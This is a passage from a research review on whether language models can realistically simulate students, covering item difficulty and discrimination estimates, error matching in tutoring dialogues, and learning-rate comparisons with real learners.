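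Those figures are somewhat inflated. They average three of Google's open Gemma models, which the researchers chose because they had done best on the same questions. Averaging all ten models gives correlations of 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74. These are still good results, and much better than those from asking models directly what percentage of students would answer correctly. That method gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 for the open models and no higher than 0.15 for GPT-4o.

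NAEP questions and their statistics are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Acquaye and colleagues reply that a model that had memorised the percentages would have done well when asked for them directly. That is reasonable for the percentages, but familiarity with the questions could still affect which ones a model gets wrong.

The models that were weaker at mathematics generally simulated students whose difficulties with the questions were closer to those of real students. When answering without a role, Gemma 2 9B got 72% of the questions right, and question difficulty for its simulated students correlated with difficulty for real students at 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5 32B got 93% right, and its correlations were 0.51 to 0.62. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that a model can simulate students who struggle only if the questions are hard for it too.

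Their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% of the questions, about as many as Gemma 3 27B (83%), but its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for Gemma. Qwen3 4B solved 93%, and its correlations were still much higher than the Llama model's. A simulator has to make its mistakes on the questions that students find hard, and the model's family seems to matter at least as much for that as its skill.

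Names had a surprisingly large effect. In classrooms of 50 students played by Gemma 2 9B, the correlations were as follows.

| How the prompt identified students | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| A random ID number | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| The same first name for everyone | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Different first names | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The different names came from a list balanced by gender and by four racial or ethnic groups. The model may act out stereotypes attached to names, or any variation in the prompt may make the simulated students less alike. Meaningless ID numbers also helped, while giving everyone the same name did not, which supports the second explanation at least in part. Sampling more students also helped, but a class of 300 scored 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74, no better in any grade than 50 students with different names.

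The Gemma models' performance also varied by topic. It was best on measurement questions and worst on grade 8 algebra, where correlations were between 0.45 and 0.64, so a test maker who relied on the overall figure would trust the simulator too much on algebra. All of these figures measure agreement in order and pattern. Acquaye and colleagues do not report how far the simulated percentages were from the real ones.

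### Brazilian exam questions and four other tests

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, from 1 to 10. Their paper, *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, focuses mainly on the absolute errors between these ratings and official IRT difficulties converted to the same scale. Because the models judged the questions rather than answering them as students, the results are more relevant to direct difficulty rating, an alternative to simulation, than to simulation itself.

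Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rank correlation, 0.37, which means it put about 62% of pairs of questions in the right order of difficulty. Its typical error was 1.97 points. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced an error of 1.19, smaller than any model's. A 3-billion-parameter Llama had the smallest error of the models, 1.40, because it rated nearly every question close to the middle, but its rank correlation was only 0.10.

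All ten models underestimated how hard the questions were. OpenAI's o3 was the worst, with ratings about three points too low on average. Three points on that scale equal two units of difficulty, the same shift as in the opening example. Brant and colleagues propose subtracting the shift, which requires some questions with known difficulties. But with a correlation of 0.37 between rated and actual difficulty, even a perfect correction would only reduce the error to about 1.11 points, compared with 1.19 from guessing the average difficulty for every question.

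Some of the weakness comes from how the questions were presented. The models received them in English translation, with written descriptions in place of diagrams and graphs, and did worse on questions that had contained pictures.

Li and colleagues tested models on both judging questions and answering them. For the judging task, 21 models rated the difficulty of questions from four exams, with the correct answer supplied. The average rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. More capable models judged difficulty better, up to a point. Llama 2 7B averaged 0.04 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, but the newer GPT-5 averaged only 0.34. The models that judge difficulty well may therefore be quite different from those that simulate students well.

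The researchers then fitted the Rasch model to the right and wrong answers of the 21 LLMs, treating each LLM as one test-taker. The resulting question difficulties had rank correlations with the human ones of 0.13 in medicine, 0.39 in SAT mathematics and about 0.3 on the two reading tests. The correlations were low mainly because the questions were too easy for the LLMs. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were each answered correctly by over 90% of the LLMs. Questions that almost every LLM gets right end up tied at the bottom of the difficulty scale, however hard they are for people.

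This contradicts the NAEP results less directly than it may seem. A class of 21 mostly strong models, each answering once as itself, is a poor substitute for 300 role-played students at four levels of ability. The SAT data also give difficulty only as easy, medium or hard. But the comparison does show that the high correlations depend on the method and the choice of models.

Averaging helped here too. When Li and colleagues averaged a model's ratings across prompts (no role, and a weak, average or strong student), GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to noise cancelling out, since no single role reliably improved the ratings. Averaging across models has a limit, however, because the models agreed with one another more than with people, and averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

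### Why discrimination is harder to recover

Two equally difficult items can differ greatly in how well they distinguish strong students from weak ones. Suppose half of all students answer each of two items correctly. On the first, 30% of weak students and 70% of strong students succeed. On the second, 50% of each group succeeds. Answers to the second item provide no information about a student's ability, so a test maker would want to remove it.

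A simulator only needs the correct average success rate on an item to get its difficulty right, but to get its discrimination right, it must also reproduce the gap between weak and strong students. If all the simulated students are about equally able, items that differ only in discrimination look the same. Sampling error is also larger for discrimination. With 50 weak and 50 strong students, the standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points, twice that of the overall success rate. It is affordable to simulate enough students to make this error negligible, but adding students doesn't make the gaps match those among real people.

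In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 42 models and 793 English reading questions from Cambridge exams. They measured discrimination as the correlation between getting an item right and a person's total score, an older statistic that serves the same purpose as the IRT slope. Discrimination averaged 0.34 among real test-takers. It was higher in the easier exams than in the harder ones, so the researchers compared questions within each level as well as across all levels. The rank correlations below are within-level.

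The models' direct estimates of the value had a median rank correlation of 0.012 with the real values, which is practically zero. The best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172, but with that many combinations, some would look better than they are by chance. Showing the models a few questions with known values taught them the usual range but did not improve how they ranked questions within a level.

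Computing the statistic from the models' own answers, with each of the 168 combinations as one test-taker, raised the rank correlation to 0.231. But the values were far off, with a typical error of 0.270, compared with 0.133 for giving every question the average value.

Role-play contributes little even to the 0.231. Forty-two models without role prompts gave 0.210, while the four prompts for a single model gave an average of −0.006. The signal comes from differences in reading ability between models. Only 8 of the 42 models scored lowest as a low student, higher as a medium one and highest as a high one. Chance would produce about seven such models, since three scores can fall in six orders. The average difference between the high and low roles was 0.56 percentage points.

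The prompts gave only brief descriptions of each level, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed ones would do better.

A weak signal can still be useful for finding bad questions. A test maker who reviewed the 20% of questions with the lowest simulated discrimination would catch 41% of the questions that really discriminate poorly, about twice as many as in a random selection of the same size. About three quarters of the questions reviewed would be fine.

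### How large are the errors on the worst items?

A correlation or an average error can also hide very large errors on a few items. A simulator might be within 5 percentage points on most questions but off by 60 on a handful, which a developer would want to know. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Iyengar, Lin and Wang, 2025) describes a way to show the whole range of errors without assuming anything about how the simulator works.

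For each question, the method compares the share of real people who answered correctly with the simulated share. The real share is uncertain because a limited number of people answered, so the method puts a confidence interval around it and records the largest gap between the simulated share and any value in that interval. For example, if 60 of 100 students get a question right, the interval might run from 50% to 70%. If the simulated share is 85%, it is 25 points from the observed share, but the method records 35, the distance to the bottom of the interval.

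It then sorts the recorded gaps from smallest to largest and plots them as a curve. The height of the curve at 0.9 is the gap that about 90% of questions should stay below. The curve is low and flat if the simulator's errors are small on every question, and rises sharply at the right end if there are rare but severe failures.

A confidence interval sometimes misses the true share, and the recorded gap may then be smaller than the true gap. Suppose the intervals contain the true share at least a fraction γ of the time. Then among the 10% of questions with the largest true gaps, at least a fraction γ will have recorded gaps at least as large as their true gaps. To bound the true gap for 90% of questions, the method therefore uses the 1 − 0.1γ quantile of the recorded gaps instead of the 0.9 quantile. This is the 0.91 quantile when γ = 0.9 and the 0.95 quantile when γ = 0.5.

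In one application, Iyengar and colleagues tested seven language models, each playing students of a given age, sex and social background, on 412 Eedi mathematics questions that had each been answered by at least 100 students. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest curve for most of its length. Random guessing and GPT-4o had the next lowest curves, close to it, and several models did no better than guessing.

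A random guesser gets every four-option question right 25% of the time, so it predicts the same difficulty for all of them and gives no information about which are harder. In He-Yueya and colleagues' experiments, which also used Eedi questions, its correlation with the real difficulties was only 0.05, and all five of their models did better. The two sets of experiments used different prompts and mostly different models, but together they show that a simulator can rank questions by difficulty better than chance and still be further from the actual percentages than a constant guess, so one measure isn't enough.

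The method's guarantee applies only to new questions drawn from the same pool as the old ones, so a curve based on arithmetic guarantees nothing about geometry. It is also weak in the curve's tail, where the gaps between simulated and real people are largest. In another application, with 235 survey questions, the strict version of the guarantee could give an informative bound for at most about 79% of new questions. For the rest, the bound was the largest error mathematically possible. More respondents per question would make the individual gaps more precise, but only more questions can extend the guarantee further into the tail. The curve also treats each question separately, so it does not test whether a simulated person who gets one question right is likely to get a similar one right.

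### What good item statistics justify

A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 is enough to sort a large pool of draft questions. A test maker can use the simulated difficulties to decide which to pilot first, flag those that look much too easy or too hard, or put practice exercises in rough order. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because real students will still answer the questions before anybody's score depends on them.

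Scoring people, however, requires difficulties with the right values, so it needs at least a small pilot to estimate the shift and the stretch. That pilot should include each kind of question on the test, since a correction based on items on measurement may be wrong for algebra. An adaptive test also uses discriminations to choose the next question, and no current evidence supports taking those from a simulator.

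Simulated students can match real scores even when the question difficulties are wrong, as with Balog and Bakken's random errors. He-Yueya and colleagues showed the same thing by shuffling each student's real results across the questions, which kept every student's score but left difficulties that had a correlation of only 0.07 with the originals. Accurate difficulties don't show that simulated students are realistic either. If the results for each question were shuffled among the students, the share of correct answers on every question would stay the same, so difficulty measured this way would match perfectly. But no student would be consistently strong or weak any more, and success on one fraction problem would no longer predict success on the next. The shuffled results would still suit a test maker who needed only the percentages, but they would be useless to a tutor that has to work out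 what a particular student understands.

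## Error and dialogue comparisons: do simulated people make human mistakes?

Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. They get 351 for 325 − 74, because they compute 7 − 2 in the tens column. The right answer is 251. On a test where 40% of the problems require borrowing, a simulator that follows this rule fails 40% of the problems, which is the same error rate as a simulator that gives a wrong answer at random 40% of the time.

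A tutor should treat the two simulators differently. The rule-following simulator gets the same problems wrong every time, with predictable answers, and one explanation of borrowing could fix all of its errors. The random simulator has no misconception to correct. On a ten-problem test with four borrowing problems, it would fail exactly those four about once in 840 attempts (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶). A tutor trained on the random simulator would have no reason to learn which explanation suits which error.

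### Wrong options in multiple-choice questions

The simplest check is whether a model favours the same wrong options as people. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models, with no persona in the prompt, on 549 NAEP questions in reading, US history and economics, and on 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. For each question, the study compared the probability that a model gave to each option's letter (A to D), averaged over four orderings of the options, with the share of test-takers who chose that option.

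Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, while people's choices were more spread out. Säuberli and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives four options 96%, 2%, 1.5% and 0.5%. With T = 3, these become 59%, 16%, 15% and 10%, which looks much more like the spread of answers in a class of students. But scaling never changes the order of the options. If most students who get the question wrong choose the last option, the model will still rank it last at any temperature.

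After temperature scaling, larger models came closer to the human choices than smaller ones did. But only a few very large models, on the easiest Cambridge level, beat a baseline that gave the right answer the same probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the distractors. These results are a best case, because the researchers chose each temperature using the same human answers they then tested it on.

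The comparison does not completely isolate distractor choices, because a model also scores worse when it wrongly estimates how many people answer a question correctly. But the baseline is weak, since it uses no information about individual questions.

### Real tutoring conversations

In a tutoring conversation there are no options to choose from, so the simulator has to produce the mistake itself. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested this with 1,911 online chats between human tutors and British students on Eedi, each about one mathematics problem. At each point in the 382 test conversations, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. The researchers compared it with the real message on seven measures:

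- act: whether both messages do the same kind of thing, such as answering, asking for information or acknowledging what the tutor wrote;
- correctness: whether both answers are right or both are wrong, when the tutor has asked a question;
- error: whether the simulator makes the same mathematical error, when the real student is wrong;
- knowledge: whether both messages imply a similar change in what the student has mastered;
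- meaning: how similar the messages are in a numerical representation of their content;
- wording: how many words they share, in the same order;
- tutor's reply: how probable the tutor's real next message is after the simulated one.

Most of the prompted simulators used GPT-4.1. Their prompts gave a personality profile, an example conversation or just an instruction to act as a student. Another simulator used GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, and its prompt also described what the researchers would measure. The fine-tuned simulators were Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 1,147 of the conversations.

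The researchers then trained some of the fine-tuned simulators further with preference optimization. Each simulator wrote four candidate messages for each turn, the researchers scored these on the average of the measures, and the training shifted the simulator towards the higher-scoring ones. In the table, 100 is a perfect match.

| Simulator | Act | Correctness | Error | Knowledge | Meaning | Wording | Tutor's reply |
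|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50.0 | 59.3 | 2.2 | 80.8 | 54.6 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| Personality profile | 52.7 | 60.4 | 3.1 | 81.4 | 57.4 | 17.7 | 19.4 |
| Example conversation | 50.9 | 59.9 | 3.2 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Reasoning model | 57.6 | 58.7 | 0.9 | 84.0 | 59.9 | 21.7 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuned 3B | 66.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 30.6 | 20.3 |
| 3B with preference optimization | 67.6 | 57.5 | 5.8 | 87.5 | 73.5 | 31.1 | 20.4 |
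| Fine-tuned 8B | 66.7 | 56.7 | 6.6 | 87.7 | 73.8 | 32.1 | 20.4 |
| 8B with preference optimization | 68.4 | 57.6 | 5.3 | 87.9 | 73.9 | 32.1 | 20.4 |
| Prompt with a summary of the real student | 51.0 | 67.6 | 18.7 | 80.6 | 60.3 | 21.1 | 19.4 |

When the real student was wrong, the simulators made the same error in only 0.9% to 8.2% of turns. The simulator in the last row had an unfair advantage, because GPT-4.1 wrote the summary after reading the whole conversation, including the student's mistakes. That simulator still failed to reproduce more than four in five of the student's errors.

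In one conversation, the student had to find the number that gives 1/6 when multiplied by 5/8, and suggested dividing 5/8 by 1/6 instead of 1/6 by 5/8. Most of the prompted simulators set up the division correctly, and the reasoning model went on to solve the whole problem. Only the 8B model with preference optimization reproduced the student's error.

A perfect score is impossible because the same student might make a different mistake on another day, and nobody knows how high a score is achievable. The count also includes turns in which the student admitted to not knowing the answer. These caveats make the low scores less damning, but they don't explain why the simulators so often gave correct answers instead.

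Fine-tuning improved every measure except correctness, where the prompted simulators scored 59% to 60% and the fine-tuned ones 56% to 58%. This gap does not show that prompting predicts students better, because a simulator can score higher on this measure by being right too often. If students answer 60% of questions correctly, a simulator that is always right agrees with them 60% of the time. One that is right on a random 60% of questions has a realistic success rate but agrees with them only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The prompted simulators scored well mostly by giving correct answers. The fine-tuned ones were also right too often, but their overall success rate was closer to the students'.

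Preference optimization added little and made error matching slightly worse. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models produced the student's error too rarely for training to reinforce it. In a separate test with the 3B model, rewarding only error matches raised the error-match rate from 5.1% to 5.6%.

Three people with experience teaching mathematics checked a sample of the messages. They judged that the 8B model with preference optimization made the same error as the student 6.1% of the time, the plain prompt 4.1%, and the prompt with the summary 24.5%. These percentages fit 3, 2 and 12 turns out of 49, so the sample confirms that matching errors are rare but is too small to show whether the fine-tuned model does better than the plain prompt.

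The messages also differed in style. Real students wrote about 4 words per message, the prompted simulator given an example conversation wrote about 11, and the 8B model trained with preference optimization wrote about 2. The fine-tuned models rarely asked questions, and their replies varied little from one student to another.

### Measuring knowledge from one message

The knowledge measure is the least direct of the seven because nobody can observe how much a student has learned from a single message. It works in four steps.

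1. GPT-4.1 marks each real student answer as right or wrong and lists the skills that each tutor question requires.
2. The researchers use these labels to train another model, which predicts from the conversation so far whether the student will answer the tutor's next question correctly. They treat its predicted probability for each skill as the student's mastery of that skill.
3. This model estimates how much mastery of each skill changes with the real message, and how much with the simulated one.
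4. Each change gets a rank from 0 (the lowest fifth of all changes) to 4 (the highest fifth). With K skills, the score is 1 − (sum of the differences in rank) / 4K.

In one example, a student had to find the numerator that makes a fraction with denominator 10 equal to 9/15. The real student replied "c", the letter of the correct option, and the simulator replied "6/10". Both are right, but "c" could be a lucky guess. Across six skills, the real message had ranks of 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the simulated one had a 3 on each. The differences add up to 8, so the score is 1 − 8/24, or about 67%.

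Scores above 80% on this measure are less impressive than they look. If all five ranks are equally common, choosing ranks at random scores 60% on average, and always choosing the middle rank scores 70%.

The knowledge measure also depends on labels from GPT-4.1 and on a weak prediction model. Human evaluators agreed fairly well with the correctness labels (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they did not check the knowledge measure itself. Given one question that a student went on to answer correctly and one that a student got wrong, the prediction model gives the first a higher probability of a correct answer only 66% of the time.

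Predicted success on the next question is also not the same as knowledge, because tutors often follow a wrong answer with an easier question, so a mistake can raise the estimate. This happened when the student who divided 5/8 by 1/6 gave a wrong answer that produced changes in the top fifth. By contrast, in BKT with ordinary guess and slip values, a wrong answer is always evidence against mastery. The measure may still detect differences between messages, but it can't establish that a simulated student learns as a real one does.

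### Predicting a student instead of playing one

Later work on the Eedi conversations got a model to make more human errors by changing its task. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a large Qwen model on these conversations and a second set from Khan Academy, where the tutor was a language model. With four kinds of role-play prompt, the simulated students made no error on 82% to 93% of the turns where the real student made one.

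In their alternative, the model predicts the student in the third person. It first describes what the student can do and whether the next message will contain a mistake and, if so, at which step. A program turns the description into limits on the reply, such as one sentence with one error at that step, and the model then writes the reply. When a real student expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, all four role-play methods gave the correct 3n − 12, but the prediction method gave 3n − 4.

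On the Eedi conversations, this method reproduced 31.5% of real errors, compared with 15% to 17% for role-play. An error counted as reproduced if GPT-5.4 gave the simulated and real errors the same labels for the kind of knowledge involved, the stage of the solution and the cause. Two different wrong answers can share all three labels, so this test is looser than mathematical equivalence, and the result is not comparable with the 8.2% from Scarlatos and colleagues.

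On the Khan Academy conversations, the figure was 56.5%, compared with 7% to 11% for role-play. Part of that gain came from the simulator making more mistakes. It made about 2.3 errors for every real one, and only a third of its errors fell on turns where the real student was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also show that overall agreement can hide missing errors. When they removed the prediction step on the Eedi conversations, the share of errors reproduced fell from 31.5% to 9.9%. Agreement on whether a message was right, wrong or neither still rose from a kappa of 0.66 to 0.74, because most real messages contain no mistake.

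### Do misconceptions survive correction?

A student with a misconception should change their answer when a tutor explains the error in their reasoning, and be less likely to change it when the explanation misses the point. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether simulators behave this way. It used problems whose wrong answers came from known faulty rules, and Eedi questions whose wrong options were labelled with misconceptions. The prompt gave the model a wrong answer and told it to act as a student who believed it. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback.

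Suppose the problem is |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution, and the student's answer is 13. Targeted feedback points out that an absolute value can't be negative. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception, such as splitting the absolute value into separate terms. Generic feedback only tells the student that the answer is wrong and asks for another try. If F is the share of simulated students who switch to the correct answer after each kind, the Selective Flip Score is

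F(targeted) − ½ × [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

A simulator scores 1 if it corrects itself only after targeted feedback, and 0 if it reacts equally to all three types of feedback. The table gives results for four of the seven models on the problems with known faulty rules.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
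| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set of problems, even when the prompt asked it to consider whether the feedback matched its reasoning. In the absolute-value example, a Qwen model given the misaligned feedback replied that absolute values can't be negative, which the feedback had not mentioned. It had apparently solved the problem from scratch. Asking models to explain their wrong answer first did not help. The stronger ones often gave an explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it as soon as they received any correction.

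A weakness of the test is that the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. One wrong answer can have several causes, as Ikram, Huang and colleagues show in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026). In one of their problems, a driver has an hour and a half to cover 120 miles and spends the first half-hour at 60 miles per hour. The driver must average 90 miles per hour for the rest of the trip, but a student could get 60 by assuming the first half-hour covered 60 miles, or by dividing the remaining 90 miles by the full hour and a half. Feedback that Do and colleagues count as misaligned might therefore fit the error the model was acting out.

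That objection does not apply to generic feedback, which contains no explanation. However, the experiment did not test human students for comparison. Some real students would find their own mistake when asked to try again, so the right score for a simulator is probably below 1. It would be surprising if more than 90% of students with a real misconception corrected themselves this way, but nobody has measured the rate for these problems.

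Do and colleagues also tried to correct this fault by fine-tuning two small models on replies written by GPT-4o-mini. In these replies, the student accepted targeted feedback but responded to other feedback by keeping the wrong answer, questioning the feedback or expressing confusion. The training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on the faulty-rule problems and 0.250 on the Eedi questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. Models trained on one set of problems also improved on the other.

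Reinforcement learning added further gains in most cases. After targeted feedback, the reward was +1 for a correction and −1 for no correction. After the other two kinds of feedback, it was −0.5 for a correction and +0.5 for no correction. When all three kinds are equally common, the average reward is two thirds of the Selective Flip Score, so raising the reward directly raises the score. But both methods teach a rule about how students should react without using data on how real students react, so they may replace an overly agreeable simulated student with an overly stubborn one.

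One of the scores in *StudentSim* measures whether a simulator reaches the corrected answer after a tutor's guidance. A simulator that corrects itself whatever the tutor writes would score well, which matters if the simulator is used to train tutors. The paper leaves open how closely this score tracks real students' reactions and suggests controlled studies to find out.

### Knowledge beyond the assigned level

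In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) looked for mistakes that simulators should have made but didn't. They examined 3,339 messages from simulated children in 130 practice conversations with teachers and trainee teachers. Each child had a written profile of what they knew and which misconceptions they had to keep. In one exercise, third-grader Raphael has the subtraction rule described at the start of this section. Asked how many apples remain when someone takes 30 from 325, he should answer 315, but the simulator gave the correct answer, 295.

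Human annotators found 488 messages that violated the profile, about 15% of the total. The true rate is lower because the study used only conversations with at least one violation. Xu and colleagues call it competence leakage when a simulator shows more ability than its profile allows. They distinguish leaked knowledge, as in the apples example, from leaked awareness, as when Raphael says that subtracting the smaller digit was a mistake.

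| Exercise | Violations | Leaked knowledge | Leaked awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, grade 1 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Identifying a substance, grade 5 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Leakage was the main problem in subtraction and science, but it accounted for at most 44% of the violations in addition. The other addition violations included cases where the child failed at something the profile listed as mastered.

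The researchers then took leaks from the subtraction and science exercises, both originally run with GPT-5.3-chat, and asked five model configurations the teacher's question again. Given only the question, GPT-5.3-chat broke Raphael's profile 61.7% of the time. The rate was 88% to 90% with the original conversation included, and 70% when the model regenerated its side of the conversation turn by turn. In science, the rate rose from 21.6% to between 33% and 47%. A simulator that passes a test with isolated questions may therefore still fail in a lesson.

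### Are stronger models better or worse at playing students?

Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less. This seems to contradict the Norwegian reading tests, where the most accurate models were the least like the children. It also conflicts with the feedback experiment by Do and colleagues, in which the models that most often solved the problems without help were the least selective.

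Ikram and colleagues provide more, though mixed, evidence against using strong models to simulate mistakes. They gave models worked solutions that contained a mistake, with the last line or two removed, and told them to continue without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the expected wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the right answer 70.4% of the time. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the expected wrong answer 40.0% of the time, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on such solutions did so 70.2% of the time. But in Google's Gemma 4 family, the largest model reached it more often than the smallest (57.6% against 42.2%). The mistakes came from GPT-3.5, so this experiment tests whether a model can follow faulty reasoning, not whether it resembles a child.

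Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. Raphael's profile states his faulty rule, lists what he has mastered and supplies phrases for him to use. The model only has to follow these detailed instructions, which stronger models tend to do better. A prompt to act as a typical fifth-grader contains no such rule, so the model has to work out what the child would get wrong. In Do's and Ikram's experiments, the model had to infer the misconception from a wrong answer or faulty working. The results from Jiang and colleagues fit this explanation, since one large model rarely made the student's errors in role-play but made many more once it had specified them in advance.

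The studies also used different measures. Xu and colleagues counted how often simulators departed from a written profile, whereas the reading tests compared simulators with real children. A simulator could therefore do perfectly on Xu and colleagues' measure without resembling any real child.

The choice of cases also limits the comparison between models, because Xu and colleagues selected questions that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage. This affects comparisons among the other configurations less directly, but all five came from OpenAI. More reasoning did not reliably reduce leakage. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on isolated questions but slightly more in conversations.

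Stronger models seem to be better at applying a stated misconception but often worse at inferring one and keeping to it. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment here varied both the model's strength and the detail of the profile while comparing the results with real students. If it is right, developers who want to use strong models will need explicit profiles. Raphael's profile covers only subtraction, and a simulated class would need many more profiles, along with data on how common each misconception is among real students.

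## Practice sequences: do simulated people learn at a human rate?

A simulated class that starts with realistic misconceptions should also lose them at a realistic speed. Tutoring software records every attempt at every exercise, so researchers know a fair amount about how fast real students improve. They know much less about simulated students. The usual check compares the average learning curves of the two groups, and a simulator can pass it even if its students don't learn the way real students do.

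### How fast real students improve

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 1.3 million observations in 27 datasets from online practice systems. The courses ran from elementary school to college and covered mathematics, science and language. In the Rasch model, the log odds of a correct answer are θ − b and stay fixed. Their model lets the log odds rise in a straight line with practice:

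log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier opportunities

The starting level and the learning rate each combine a general value with an adjustment for the student and another for the skill. Students typically started at about 65% accuracy and gained about 0.1 log odds per practice opportunity, or roughly 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, a student who starts at 65% reaches 75% after five opportunities and 83% after ten.

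*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that students differed far more in initial knowledge than in learning rate. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needs about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needs about 4. A student at the 25th percentile of learning rate needs about 8, and one at the 75th needs about 7. If this is right, a realistic simulated class should vary widely in initial knowledge and only a little in learning rate.

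In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) found the same pattern among more than 15,000 students who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by the researchers' employer. But the average gain ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 log odds per opportunity across the six topics in the study. A simulator calibrated to the general figure of 0.1 would learn too slowly on all six, so the human benchmark has to come from the same exercises the simulator will practise.

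"Astonishing" may also be too strong a word. In a blog post, *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the learning rates are less alike than the language suggests. The numbers give this some support. In the 27 datasets, learning rates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 0.018 log odds, about a fifth of the typical rate of 0.09. In the MATHia topics, the difference was between 4% and 26% of the average rate.

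Skycak also objects that the measured rate leaves out whatever students learn from the lesson before practice begins. Someone who learns a lot from the lesson may need few exercises and still have an ordinary learning rate. Likewise, a language model simulating a student might take in everything from a written lesson at once, which would give it a high starting level but a normal-looking learning rate.

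### Which answers go into the estimate

Lee and colleagues refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and found that the estimated learning rates depend heavily on how much practice the analysis includes. In most datasets, students practised most skills only a few times, but a minority of sequences contained dozens or hundreds of attempts. In one online course, 16% of the sequences contained 80% of the data.

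When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118% across 20 datasets. The average learning rate also rose, from a median of 0.088 to 0.126, while the spread of starting knowledge hardly changed. In nine datasets, they could also fit short and long sequences separately. In a middle-school geometry dataset, the average rate was 0.28 in sequences of up to ten attempts and 0.13 in longer ones.

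One likely reason is that learning slows as students approach mastery, so a straight line fitted to the first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to a hundred. Another is that the amount of practice depends on how well the student is doing. Many tutors end practice on a skill once a student seems to have mastered it, while students who struggle continue. Lee and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they stress that their results do not show that students really learn at very different rates.

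When a tutor releases successful students, a perfect simulator can look wrong. With the BKT values used earlier (initial mastery 0.3, learning 0.1, guess 0.2, slip 0.1), a real class scores 41%, 46% and 50% on the first three exercises. If the tutor then releases everyone who got all three right, the remaining students score 44% on the fourth. If simulated students with identical parameters all continue to the fourth exercise, they score 54%. Real performance appears to decline while simulated performance keeps rising, although both groups learn in the same way.

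Real data contain such distortions. Lee and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis of the Cognitive Tutor in which Murray and colleagues split students into subgroups on skills where the overall curve looked flat. The subgroups showed learning on about 70% of those skills.

### The full BKT test

A thorough test of whether a simulator learns like real students has five steps.

1. Collect answer sequences from real students on one skill, set some of the students aside, and fit BKT to the rest.
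2. Give the simulator the same exercises in the same order, with the same feedback and the same rule for when to stop. Each simulated student has to keep a record of its own earlier attempts.
3. Fit BKT to the simulated answers with the same software and settings.
4. Compare initial mastery, learning, guess and slip between the two fits, along with the uncertainty in each.
5. Use both sets of parameters to predict the answers of the real students set aside in step 1. If the simulator is well calibrated, its parameters should predict them almost as well as the real ones do.

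Step 4 shows how the simulation is wrong. A high value for initial mastery means that the simulated students already knew the material, while a high learning value means that they learn too quickly. The statistics are routine. Pradhan and colleagues designed their software partly to compare BKT parameters between groups of students taught in different ways, and the same comparison could be made between real and simulated students.

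Step 5 shows how much an error matters. The chance of a correct next answer is

mastery × (1 − slip) + (1 − mastery) × guess

where mastery is the updated estimate after the previous answer. Suppose a real student with the values above gets the first exercise wrong. The real parameters give a 30% chance of success on the next one. If the simulated class has a learning value of 0.5 and is otherwise identical, its parameters give 57%.

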